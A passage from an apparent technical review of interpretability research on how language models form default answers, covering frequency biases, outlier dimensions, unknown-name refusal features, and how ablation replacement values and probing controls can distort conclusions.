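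Defaults like this can mislead a study of stereotypes. Jumelet and colleagues replaced the monks and nuns with job titles. The network preferred "he" in 100% of sentences with two stereotypically male jobs, such as doctor, and in 84.6% of sentences with two stereotypically female jobs, such as nurse and housekeeper. Only the difference between these figures is evidence about how the network represents the jobs, because the default could produce most of the "he" answers in both cases.

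The male default matches class frequency, as "he" is nearly four times as common as "she" in the training corpus. That ratio corresponds to 1.39 nats, which is close to the gap in the output bias. For verbs, the plural forms in the agreement test are more than five times as common as the singular ones, and the output bias follows this frequency, but the gates push towards the singular and usually outweigh the bias. Label frequency in the training data is therefore not enough to predict the default.

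However, the verb count includes phrases such as "to greet" and "we greet", so it doesn't show which form is more common after a phrase like "The boy near the car". Perhaps the output bias reflects how common a form is in the whole corpus, while the gates reflect how common it is where a third-person verb is expected. Jumelet and colleagues didn't test this, and they suggest studying a wider range of models before drawing general conclusions about defaults and frequency.

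### How the number bias changes during training

The first default that transformers learn for choosing between singular and plural verbs follows the frequency of each verb form. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) tested Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, which have many publicly available versions saved during training. They used ten training runs per size and calculated accuracy separately for each combination of subject and attractor.

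At first, the models almost always preferred "is" to "are", whatever the subject. For the other verbs, they preferred the plural form. Both preferences match the training corpus, where "is" occurs about 2.5 times as often as "are", and "greet" about 13 times as often as "greets". "Stimulate" is only about twice as common as "stimulates", and the early preference for it was much smaller. A model at this stage has no single default for number, so a researcher who tested it only with "is" and "are" would wrongly conclude that it defaults to the singular for all verbs.

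The model next began to make the verb agree with the nearest noun, between about 128 and 512 training steps for "is" and "are". During this period, accuracy rose sharply for plural subjects with plural attractors but not for plural subjects with singular attractors, and it fell for singular subjects with plural attractors. It improved in all conditions only later. The same model could therefore fail on "The boys near the car" because of word frequency at one point in training and because of the attractor at another.

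Michaelov and Arnett also show that a default can depend on the scoring rule. The models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and some singular verbs, such as "admires", take two tokens while the plural takes one. A two-token word's log-probability is the sum of two negative numbers, which tends to lower its score. When Michaelov and Arnett averaged the log-probabilities over tokens instead, the two-token singular scored higher than the plural except early in training. For these verbs, changing the scoring rule can switch the same model's apparent default from plural to singular.

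Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, found a similar early bias in 48 GPT-2 models they trained from scratch on Wikipedia text. Accuracy on plural verbs rose sharply at the start and then dropped, while accuracy on singular verbs dropped and then rose. The models overcame this plural bias in simple sentences, but it lasted until the end of training in questions and in sentences with a relative clause between subject and verb. Accuracy on some of the other grammar tests drifted towards 0%, and Evanson and colleagues think the plural bias is the likely reason. If so, a default can persist in constructions a model hasn't mastered long after it has disappeared from easy ones.

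### What pushes transformers towards frequent words

Neither training study looks inside the models for the source of the bias. One possible source is the last step before the logits. A transformer normalizes its final state, which means rescaling it to a standard size, and multiplies each unit by a learned weight. Some models also add a learned bias c. If x is the rescaled state, g the weights and W the matrix that produces the logits, then

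logits = W · (g · x + c) = W · (g · x) + W · c

W · c is the same for every input, so it acts like the LSTM's output bias. Pythia has such a bias, but Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 don't. In models without one, units whose values hardly change between inputs can make certain words consistently more likely.

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, found units in the last layer that favor frequent tokens. They call a unit an outlier dimension if its typical absolute value is in the top 1% of all values in that layer. Each of the eight models they studied has between 4 and 38 of them, out of several thousand units. They gave the models 50,000 passages of 100 words and had them predict the next token. They set the outlier dimensions to zero and counted how often the models were right and how many different tokens they predicted.

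| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, zeroed | Different tokens, intact | Different tokens, zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
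| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| StableLM 12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

In the first five models, zeroing the outlier dimensions lowered accuracy and made the predictions more varied, because the models chose common words less often. Zeroing the same number of random units never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. When Macocco and colleagues instead kept only the outlier dimensions and zeroed everything else, Pythia predicted just 195 different tokens, and "the" made up 15,272 of its 50,000 predictions.

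The outlier dimensions push towards common words whether or not those words fit. When Pythia predicted "States", correctly or incorrectly, its outlier dimensions still added about 5 to the logit of "the", but the other units added even more to the logit of "States". Macocco and colleagues therefore compare the outlier dimensions to a constant term. In Pythia, this constant push seems to come from fixed parameters. Of 39 unusually large values in the final normalization bias, 20 belong to outlier dimensions. Large normalization weights and the last MLP's output matrix also boost many of the same units.

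This mechanism isn't universal. Removing the outlier dimensions had little effect on OPT and Gemma, and it made StableLM's predictions less varied. Macocco and colleagues also mention that Puccetti and colleagues had seen the opposite in BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. BERT tended to predict more common words after its outlier dimensions were removed. The two groups defined these dimensions differently, so the results may not concern the same units.

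The preference for common words also appears earlier in training than the outlier dimensions do. At step 500, Pythia 12B had only one such dimension, and zeroing it changed nothing, yet the model already overused words like "the" and "and". By step 4,000 it had 38, but zeroing them lowered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. At step 64,000, zeroing the outlier dimensions lowered accuracy by 5.4 points. So the same default can move from one part of a network to another during training.

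These results allow another explanation of the flip from "greet" to "greets" in the running example. Removing the outlier dimensions should favour the rarer of two verb forms, which in English is usually the singular. The flip can therefore come from word frequency if the ablation removes a push towards common words that had favoured "greet". Macocco and colleagues didn't test agreement, so this remains a prediction.

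Smaller adjustments come from single neurons in the last MLP. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons that act through word frequency. They defined a frequency direction in logit space by taking the logarithm of each token's frequency and subtracting the average. Then they set one neuron at a time to its average value and measured the change in the model's loss (its prediction error), first without and then with the logits restored along that direction. If restoring them undoes much of the change, the neuron works mainly by making common words more or less likely. For the strongest of these neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B, the frequency direction accounted for about 60% of the effect.

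Such a neuron need not favour common words. When neuron 417 in layer 23 of Pythia 410M is more active, it suppresses common words and promotes rare ones, which moves the model's output closer to the word frequencies of the corpus. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model otherwise predicts common words more often than they occur in the corpus. Macocco and colleagues found the same excess in Pythia 12B. Setting neuron 417 to its average moved the model's output further from the corpus frequencies and made the model more confident in predictions that were already correct. Ablating a neuron of this kind can therefore strengthen the preference for common words without removing any evidence about the subject.

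Stolfo and colleagues also describe entropy neurons, which enlarge the final state along directions that barely affect the logits. Normalization then shrinks the rest of the state, so the model becomes less confident while the ranking of the words stays almost the same. The normalization bias is added after this shrinking, so it could change the answer in a close case. Suppose the rest of the state favours "greet" by 1 nat and the bias favours "greets" by 0.6. Halving the first figure changes the margin for "greet" from +0.4 to −0.1, so the answer becomes "greets". An ablation that happened to enlarge the final state could therefore expose a default without changing any number unit. This is an inference from the arithmetic, not a measured result.

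### Defaults that evidence has to switch off

A default can also come from units that are active unless something inhibits them. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's chat models. They trained a second network to imitate the model's internal computation with a large set of components, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers usually call these components features and name them after the texts that activate them.

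The example concerns questions about people the model has no information about. When the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the chat format, it continued with "Pickleball". In the chat format, it apologized and said it could find no record of him. Training on ordinary text leads the model to guess, because the name of a sport usually follows such words. Later training as an assistant taught it to decline.

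The mechanism starts with features that respond to any prompt in the chat format. They activate a group of "can't answer" features, which lead to the apology. Any personal name seems to add to this by activating "unknown name" features. A famous name such as Michael Jordan also activates "known answer" features, and these inhibit the "can't answer" group, so the model can reply "Basketball". On this account, the model declines to answer about Batkin because nothing has inhibited the "can't answer" features, and it doesn't need to recognize the name as unknown.

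The researchers tested this by changing the features directly. When they activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the "can't answer" features became weaker and the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited the "known answer" features for Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". The Jordan result may simply mean that the default response was no longer inhibited. Seen alone, it could also suggest that the ablation had erased what the model knew about Jordan or uncovered a belief that he was unknown, but those explanations are more complicated.

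The same mechanism can explain a mistake the model made when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It named a famous paper that he didn't write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, presumably because his name was familiar. When the researchers inhibited these features strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model declined to answer.

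Activating the "unknown name" features for Michael Jordan unexpectedly didn't make the model decline to answer. The researchers also had to change the features by large amounts relative to their normal activity to get interesting effects. They took this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) earlier found related directions in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They used sparse autoencoders, which express a model's internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large collection. They asked the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for directions that were active for one group and not the other across all four types of name. The best "unknown"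 direction was active for "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", and the best "known" direction was active for the correct names.

The autoencoders came from the version of Gemma without chat training, but the directions also affected the chat version. Ferrando and colleagues asked the 2-billion-parameter chat model 100 questions about unknown names of each type. When they added the "unknown" direction to the internal state, the model declined almost every time. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, although in one example it made the model invent facts about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown. Refusals fell sharply when they changed the model's weights so that no component could write along the "unknown" direction. The effects were similar but weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1.

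These additions were about twice the size of the internal state, so they show that the directions can influence refusals, but not how much they do so at normal strength. Removing the "unknown" direction is better evidence of its influence at normal strength, because it takes away only what the model itself would have written to the internal state.

A direction that is active for unknown names could detect unfamiliarity, or it could be active by default for any name until the model recognizes it, like the "unknown name" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Under either explanation, the direction would be highly active for Wilson Brown and less active for LeBron James, and removing it would reduce refusals. Ferrando and colleagues excluded directions that were active on more than 2% of random tokens. This means the "unknown" direction can't be active all the time, but it could still be active by default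 whenever a name appears.

The weak effect of the "known" direction is a little easier to explain if Gemma relies on an active signal that a name is unknown. If recognizing a name were enough to stop refusals, adding the "known" direction should have reduced them much more. But the model may need more than this one direction to treat a name as familiar.

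## What each ablation method puts in place of the removed signal

When an experimenter disables a unit in a network, the later layers still multiply that unit's value by their weights, so the experimenter has to choose a number to replace it. This choice alone can determine whether the network appears to default to the singular or the plural.

### Five replacement values

Let a(x) be a unit's value on input x. For directional ablation, let h(x) be the whole internal state, v a direction of length 1, and μ the average state.

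| Method | What the later layers receive | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Zero means "no information" to the later layers |
| Mean | the average of a over a reference dataset | The average value is neutral |
| Resample | a(x′), where x′ is a random input from the dataset | Values from real inputs do little harm, and their information averages out over many draws |
| Directional | h(x) − [v · (h(x) − μ)] v | The feature lies along v, and v carries nothing else |
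| Optimal | the constant c with the lowest average loss | The least harmful constant carries no information about the input |

Zero ablation needs no reference data, but it removes more than the signal. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average and its variation around that average. Mean ablation removes only the variation, while zero ablation removes both. The average contributes to the constant term in the margin, so if a head adds 2 nats to the margin in favour of the plural verb in every sentence, zeroing it shifts the default by 2 nats towards the singular.

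Mean ablation leaves that constant in place, but its value then depends on the reference data. An average can also contain information about a particular input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* calculated a separate average for each position in the prompt, except for the later positions, which it pooled. Only the longest prompt reaches the last position, so a separate average there would have been that prompt's own value.

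Resampling always gives the unit a value that it takes for some real input, but this value carries the other input's information and may come from a different kind of word. In the same paper, resampling did relatively little harm on a task whose prompts all followed one template, but a relatively large amount on a task with several sentence structures, where the same position could hold a name in one prompt and a verb in another.

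Directional ablation gives every state the same position along v as the average state, μ, and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. Grammatical number therefore survives if another direction also encodes it. A simpler formula leaves out μ and moves every state to zero along v. If plural sentences lie at 5 along v and singular ones at 1, this formula moves both past the singular value.

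### One behaviour, opposite defaults

The following example is constructed. The margin for the plural verb is the sum of one number unit, a, and a constant from the rest of the network, r:

m = a + r

In the one-sided model, a is +4 after a plural subject and 0 after a singular one, and r is −1. In the two-sided model, a is +2 after a plural subject and −2 after a singular one, and r is +1. Both models have a margin of +3 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, so they behave identically until someone ablates the unit.

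| Replacement for a | One-sided model | Two-sided model |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | a = 0, margin −1: always singular | a = 0, margin +1: always plural |
| Mean, 50% singular data | a = 2, margin +1: always plural | a = 0, margin +1: always plural |
| Mean, 80% singular data | a = 0.8, margin −0.2: always singular | a = −1.2, margin −0.2: always singular |
| Resample, 50% singular data | a = 4 or 0, margin +3 or −1: plural half of the time | a = +2 or −2, margin +3 or −1: plural half of the time |

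Zeroing the unit gives the two models opposite "defaults", even though they differ only in that the one-sided model has 2 more in the unit and 2 less in the rest of the network. Mean ablation gives the same result for both models because the mean shifts with the unit's values. Mean ablation still isn't neutral, because changing the reference data from 50% to 80% singular switches the ablated model from always answering plural to always answering singular.

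Zeroing the one-sided unit sets it to its singular value instead of removing the information about grammatical number. The margin for plural sentences drops from +3 to −1, exactly the margin of an intact singular sentence, so the singular verbs in these sentences are not evidence that singular is the model's default.

The resampling results also depend on how the experimenter summarizes them. On balanced data, the average margin of +1 suggests a preference for the plural, but the model chooses the plural in only half of the runs, which suggests no preference. The margin in each run is fairly large in one direction or the other, because the model receives a clear signal from another sentence.

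### Values that later layers never saw in training

So far, the example has assumed that the margin rises linearly with a. Training doesn't guarantee this, because it adjusts the later layers only for the values they receive, which are 0 and 4 in the one-sided model. Suppose the later layers use 2 · max(0, a − 2) instead of a. This expression is 0 when a is 0 and 4 when a is 4, so the intact margins are still −1 and +3. But at the balanced mean, a = 2, the expression is 0 and the margin is −1, so mean ablation now always produces the singular instead of the plural.

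Real units can have gaps like this between their usual values. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) plotted the values of neurons inside attention heads. Most neurons had values spread roughly symmetrically around zero, so zero and mean ablation would be almost the same for them. A minority did not, and one neuron in RoBERTa had values with two peaks, neither at zero. The mean of such a neuron's values can fall between the peaks, at a value the neuron seldom takes.

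Pochinkov and colleagues suggested using each neuron's most common value instead, which they suspected is its resting value, the one it takes when the input contains nothing relevant to it. They tested this "peak ablation" by disabling randomly chosen attention neurons in four models. The intact Mistral 7B predicted 60.1% of tokens correctly. With half of the neurons disabled, it predicted 51.3% correctly with peak values, 49.7% with averages and 48.0% with zeros. Values taken from random or generated text left accuracy between 17.9% and 27.0%.

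The ranking of the three constants changed from model to model. In an image model, the choice among them made no significant difference. With 90% of RoBERTa's attention neurons disabled, accuracy was 11.2% when zeros replaced their activations and 6.4% when peak values did.

Peak ablation doesn't solve the problem for a number unit either. If the unit has one usual value for singular subjects and another for plural ones, peak ablation sets it to the value for whichever is more common in the data. On data that is 80% singular, it would set a to 0 in the one-sided model and to −2 in the two-sided one, so both models would treat every sentence as singular.

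A replacement value can also be normal for the unit itself but unusual in combination with the other units' values. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* points out that the other neurons in a layer almost determine any one neuron's value, so changing that neuron alone nearly always creates a combination that the later layers have never received. Rejecting ablations for this reason would rule out nearly all of them. The paper proposes the more useful criterion of whether the new value misleads the later computation, which an unfamiliar combination doesn't necessarily do.

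Training can make a particular replacement value neutral. Dropout, a common technique, sets random units to zero during training, so later layers learn to treat a zero as missing information. But dropout also encourages a network to spread the same computation over many units, which makes that computation harder to locate. Retraining an existing model with dropout also changes the model the researcher wanted to study.

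### Optimal ablation can return the class frequency

Optimal ablation replaces the signal with a constant, usually chosen by gradient descent to make the average loss as low as possible. No random replacement that is independent of the input can do better than the best constant, because its average loss is an average of the losses from the constants it might produce, which can't be lower than the lowest of those losses. If the later computation is linear and the loss is squared error, the best constant is the mean, so optimal ablation is the same as mean ablation.

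Language models usually use log loss instead, which penalizes a low probability for the correct word. Suppose that the ablated unit was the only part of the network with information about number, so r is the same for every sentence. If we count only the two verb forms, a replacement value c gives the plural verb the probability

q = 1 / (1 + e^−(c + r))

If a share p of the evaluation sentences is plural, the average log loss is

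−p · log q − (1 − p) · log(1 − q)

The slope of this expression with respect to the margin is q − p. The loss is therefore lowest where q equals p, which means

c + r = log(p / (1 − p))

The right-hand side is the log odds of the plural in the evaluation set. If 80% of the sentences are singular, it is log(0.2 / 0.8), or −1.39. The ablated model then gives the singular verb a probability of 80% in every sentence, so the singular always ranks first. In a balanced set, the margin is 0 and the two verbs are equally probable. A "singular default" reported from the unbalanced set therefore reflects only the proportion of singular sentences in that set.

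The margin of −1.39 requires c = −0.39 in the one-sided model and c = −2.39 in the two-sided one. Both values lie outside the unit's range. The least harmful constant can therefore also be one that the later layers have never received.

Some evidence about grammatical number usually survives an ablation. If c still adds directly to the margin, the slope of the loss with respect to c becomes the average difference between the predicted plural probability and the correct label, which is 1 for plural and 0 for singular. This average is zero at the best constant, so the model's average plural probability still equals the share of plural sentences, even though its answers may differ from sentence to sentence.

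*Optimal ablation for interpretability* uses a slightly different loss, which compares the ablated model's predictions with the intact model's instead of with the correct labels. The derivation is the same, except that p becomes the intact model's average plural probability. In the constructed example, the intact model gives the plural a probability of 95% after plural subjects and 27% after singular ones. On a balanced set, the average is 61%, so the best margin is +0.45 and the ablated model always answers with the plural. On the set with 80% singular sentences, the average is 41%, so the best margin is −0.38 and the answer is always singular. With this loss, the ablated model's plural probability matches the frequency of plural sentences only if the intact model's average does.

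### How much the methods disagree in practice

The same paper compared the methods on GPT-2 Small, which has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks. The model had to continue sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". The paper ablated one head or block at a time and measured the loss as the KL divergence between the intact and ablated models' output probabilities, which is zero when they match and grows as they differ more. For comparison, it also took replacement values from the same sentence with different names.

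| Replacement | Average loss | Rank correlation with the yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 0.907 |

For the median component, the optimal constant caused 11% as much loss as zero and 33% as much as the mean. None of these replacements carries information about the sentence, so the extra loss from zero and the mean must come from the inserted values. Most of the measured importance of a typical component under zero ablation was therefore a side effect of inserting zero.

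This is strong evidence that the size of a zero-ablation effect can mislead, but weaker evidence that optimal ablation is safe for studying defaults. The correct name changes from prompt to prompt, so a constant that favours one name helps little. But when there are only two verb forms and one is more common, a constant that favours the common form can help a lot.

The replacement also affects where researchers locate a computation. In another test, the paper removed the information about the subject from prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". It then restored the original values of a few layers of GPT-2 XL at a time and measured how much of the correct answer's lost probability came back. An older version of this test adds random noise to the subject, whereas this one replaces the subject with an optimal constant. With noise, restoring any five neighbouring attention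 layers at the last word recovered at most 20.2%. With the constant, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6%. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 looked more involved with noise, recovering 7.0% on average, compared with 1.7% with the constant.

Comparisons on newer models have found much closer agreement between replacing a signal with zeros and replacing it with its average. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. They found the components that mattered most for each task, disabled each set using zeros or averages, and measured the drop in accuracy on every task. The drops under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 for sets of attention heads and MLP blocks. For sets of individual neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how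 they selected the neurons.

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) disabled five attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B that it had selected for a set of school maths problems. Replacing the heads' outputs with zeros reduced performance on these problems by 40.6%, and replacing them with averages reduced it by 36.3%. This difference is small compared with the variation between samples of the problems.

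These results suggest that the choice between zeros and averages often matters little for deciding which large components a task needs. They don't show which answer the model defaults to, because accuracy doesn't measure that. In the one-sided model, zeroing the unit and setting it to its balanced mean both reduce accuracy on a balanced test from 100% to 50%, but one method makes the model produce only singular verbs and the other only plural ones.

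Zero ablation and mean ablation can also rank attention heads differently. Suppose head A adds between 1.9 and 2.1 to the plural margin in every sentence, whatever its subject, while head B adds 1 after plural subjects and subtracts 1 after singular ones. Zeroing changes the margin by about 2 for A and by 1 for B, so A looks about twice as important. Mean ablation on data balanced between singular and plural subjects changes the margin by at most 0.1 for A and by 1 for B, so B looks at least ten times as important. Only B carries useful information about the subject's number. A supports a default plural answer, so zeroing it may change many answers without removing any evidence about number.

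Mean ablation doesn't always give such a clear ranking. In preliminary experiments, *Thinking Sparks!* found that its versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished between groups of heads, and it used zeros for its main results. The paper interprets a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the head's complete output, which is sensible because that output includes the constant.

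Two experiments that both ablate with zeros can get unrelated results if they insert the zeros at different points. An attention block concatenates its heads' outputs and multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. Zeroing one head's section before this multiplication disables that head, but zeroing a section of the same size afterwards removes a bit of every head. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found an existing program that mistakenly zeroed after the multiplication, and compared the two versions on GPT-2 Small. The model saw a sequence of four words, then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth.

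Across the 144 heads, the effects in the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and the two versions shared none of their five most important heads. Random variation between sentences probably didn't cause this difference, because the correct version gave almost the same ranking of heads on two separate halves of the data. Huang tested only replacement with zeros and acknowledges that part of the measured effects may come from giving the model a value that never occurred in training.

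### Missingness bias in image models

In image models, the replacement itself can produce what looks like a default answer. Researchers often black out regions of a picture and check whether the predicted class changes, to find out which regions a classifier relies on. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out random squares covering half of each picture they gave to ResNet-50, a photograph classifier. The predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Jain and colleagues call this shift missingness bias.

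Jain and colleagues think the network gave the same few answers for many different pictures because it was using the pattern of black squares, which looks rather like a crossword puzzle, instead of the visible parts of each picture. If so, the answers could easily be mistaken for a default, but the network was responding to evidence that the experimenters had inserted, much like a model that receives a singular value in place of a plural one.

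They also tested a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and can process any subset of them, so they could leave patches out altogether. The predictions then stayed spread fairly evenly over the classes, and when a prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the old one. Retraining ResNet-50 on pictures with half of the patches blacked out also reduced the bias. An internal unit can't be left out the way a patch can, because the later layers have a fixed weight for it and must multiply that weight by some value.

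*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a similar shift in a model that detects tumours in brain scans. Blacking out parts of a scan moved the predictions towards "healthy", even when the central areas most likely to contain the tumour remained visible. This case is harder to interpret than the crossword puzzles because the model may answer "healthy" whenever it lacks evidence of a tumour, which would be a true default, or the black patches may resemble part of a healthy scan.

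Sridhar and colleagues measure missingness bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class for masked and for intact inputs. To correct it, they multiply the model's logits by a matrix and add a constant for each class, training both to reproduce the predictions for the intact inputs. This often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining the whole model. They also tested the correction on Llama-3.1-8B, using medical questions in which some words were replaced with a placeholder. They conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial problem in the model's outputs.

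The result supports this conclusion only in part. Their measure compares totals, so a model that assigned labels at random in the right proportions would get a perfect score. The correction also favours the right proportions by design, because training a constant with log loss makes the average probabilities match the class frequencies, whether or not the masked input still contains useful evidence (the derivation is the same as for optimal ablation). Sridhar and colleagues report that accuracy also held up or improved, which is better evidence that the model could still use what remained visible. But if one class is much more common than the others, predicting it more often can raise accuracy even when the visible input contains nothing useful.

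## Using probes to check what an intervention removed

An ablation should leave no information about grammatical number in the units it changes. One way to check is with a probe, a classifier trained to predict number from the model's internal state. If the probe can still distinguish "boy" from "boys" after the ablation, some information has survived, but the model may never use it. A probe also has to give an answer when the state contains no evidence of number, so it can have its own default.

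### What an accurate probe may be reading

Suppose two units, a and c, are both +1 after plural subjects and −1 after singular ones, and the margin for the plural verb is 3a + 0·c − 1. A probe that reads c classifies every sentence correctly, but erasing c never changes the model's choice of verb. Training the probe can't reveal this because it uses only the internal states and the labels, not the weights that map those states to the output.

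A probe can also learn the task by itself. If it can recognize the word "boys" in the state, it can learn from its training examples that this word is plural, whether or not the network represents it as plural. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this risk on ELMo, an older LSTM language model. The probes assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. A control task instead assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. ELMo can't have learned these random tags, so a probe has to recognize each word and memorize its tag.

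| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real tags and 21.6 points more accurate on the random ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech, since the probe could have memorized most of the answers. Hewitt and Liang call the difference in the last column "selectivity", but later work on interventions uses that word for something else, so "control gap" is clearer here.

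The control gap also depends on the state that the probe reads. With a linear probe, accuracy was slightly lower on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but the control gap was larger, at 31.4 points compared with 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to read from the first layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the paper had suggested the opposite. *Probing via Prompting* therefore questions the assumption that success on random tags comes from the probe alone.

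*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes the control task for giving a single random tag to words such as "love", which can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy for such a task is to memorize the tag of each known word and give every new word the most frequent tag, so even the control score can come partly from default answers.

Controls that assign random tags to words don't catch every shortcut a probe can use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed. Success was more common for states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which kept the success rate at each position but broke any other link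 between labels and states. Probes trained on the real labels beat the controls by an average of 0.284 in AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. For grammatical number, researchers could shuffle the labels among sentences whose attractors have the same number. A probe that uses only the attractor would then do about as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, control for correlated features with an encoding probe, a regression that reconstructs the internal state from a list of features instead of predicting features from the state. They then leave out one set of features, refit the regression and measure how much less of the state's variance it explains. For BERT, they used syntactic features, such as parts of speech, and fixed word vectors that don't depend on the sentence. Leaving out either set made the reconstruction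 worse, and leaving out the word vectors had a larger effect. The syntactic features therefore explain some of the state's variance that the word vectors don't.

This may not all be grammar, because the syntactic set includes each word's position and the length of the sentence, and the word vectors are an imperfect substitute for word identity. The method is more convincing as a warning about ordinary probes. In a speech model tuned to identify speakers, an ordinary probe could still decode speech sounds from the top layers, but phonetic features barely helped to reconstruct those layers. The method can also understate a feature's importance, because a direction that accounts for little of the variance can still determine the verb.

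Neither control shows what the model uses, which is why Shen and colleagues describe their probe as observational. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats a large control gap as a sign that the state encodes the feature. That inference is reasonable, but the unused unit c in the example could also show a large gap.

### Erasing a feature and comparing with random erasure

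Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a feature by erasing it from the model's internal state and measuring the effect on its predictions. *Amnesic Probing* (2020), which introduced the method, found that high probe accuracy doesn't mean the model uses the information to predict words.

The original experiments erased features with iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. For a feature with two values, INLP trains a linear classifier and finds the direction perpendicular to its decision boundary. It then sets every state's component along this direction to zero, as in the simpler formula for directional ablation in the previous section, so the classifier gives every state the same score. Because other directions may also encode number, INLP trains a new classifier on the altered states, removes its direction, and repeats until accuracy is low enough. With more than two classes, each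 round removes one direction per class. Twenty rounds with 41 classes can produce 820 directions, more than the 768 dimensions of BERT's internal state.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiments with two methods that remove far fewer directions. For each class, mean projection subtracts the average state of all other classes from the average state of that class and removes the resulting direction. LEACE removes all information that a linear classifier could use, with the smallest possible average squared change to the states.

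LEACE makes the average state the same for every class, so no linear classifier can get a lower log loss than the best constant answer. A linear classifier's average score for a class is its score for that class's average state, so singular and plural sentences have the same average score. Log loss is convex, so the average loss over many scores can't be lower than the loss at their average. Giving every sentence the average score would therefore do at least as well. A nonlinear classifier might still do better than a constant answer. If half the plural states lie at −2 along some direction and half at +2, with the singular ones at 0, the averages are equal but the classes are easy to tell apart.

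Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured how often BERT predicted the right word after each erasure. The table shows results for the version in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. The intact model scored 94.12% in this version. Each method's random control removed as many directions as the method did, but chose them at random.

| Erased feature | INLP | Random | Mean projection | Random | LEACE | Random |
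|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.74% | 4.67% | 79.49% | 93.98% | 86.82% | 93.71% |
| Detailed word class | 14.60% | 4.86% | 65.39% | 93.85% | 70.96% | 94.01% |
| Broad word class | 72.95% | 90.21% | 86.87% | 94.05% | 90.18% | 93.95% |

The random control helps separate the effect of losing a feature from general damage. With mean projection and LEACE, removing random directions did almost no harm, so the larger drops probably come from losing the information in the chosen directions. With INLP, removing random directions did more harm than removing the chosen ones for two of the three features. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that INLP can't establish a causal link there.

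However, the random control for INLP wasn't a fair match because it removed far more independent dimensions than INLP did. INLP's directions overlap, while random ones hardly do. In the version where BERT couldn't see the word, removing 738 INLP directions eliminated only 425 of the 768 independent dimensions, while removing 738 random directions should eliminate all but 30. The similarity between the original and altered states fits this. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, it was 0.19 for random directions and 0.50 for INLP. INLP may still cause a lot of general damage, but the failed comparison is poor evidence of it.

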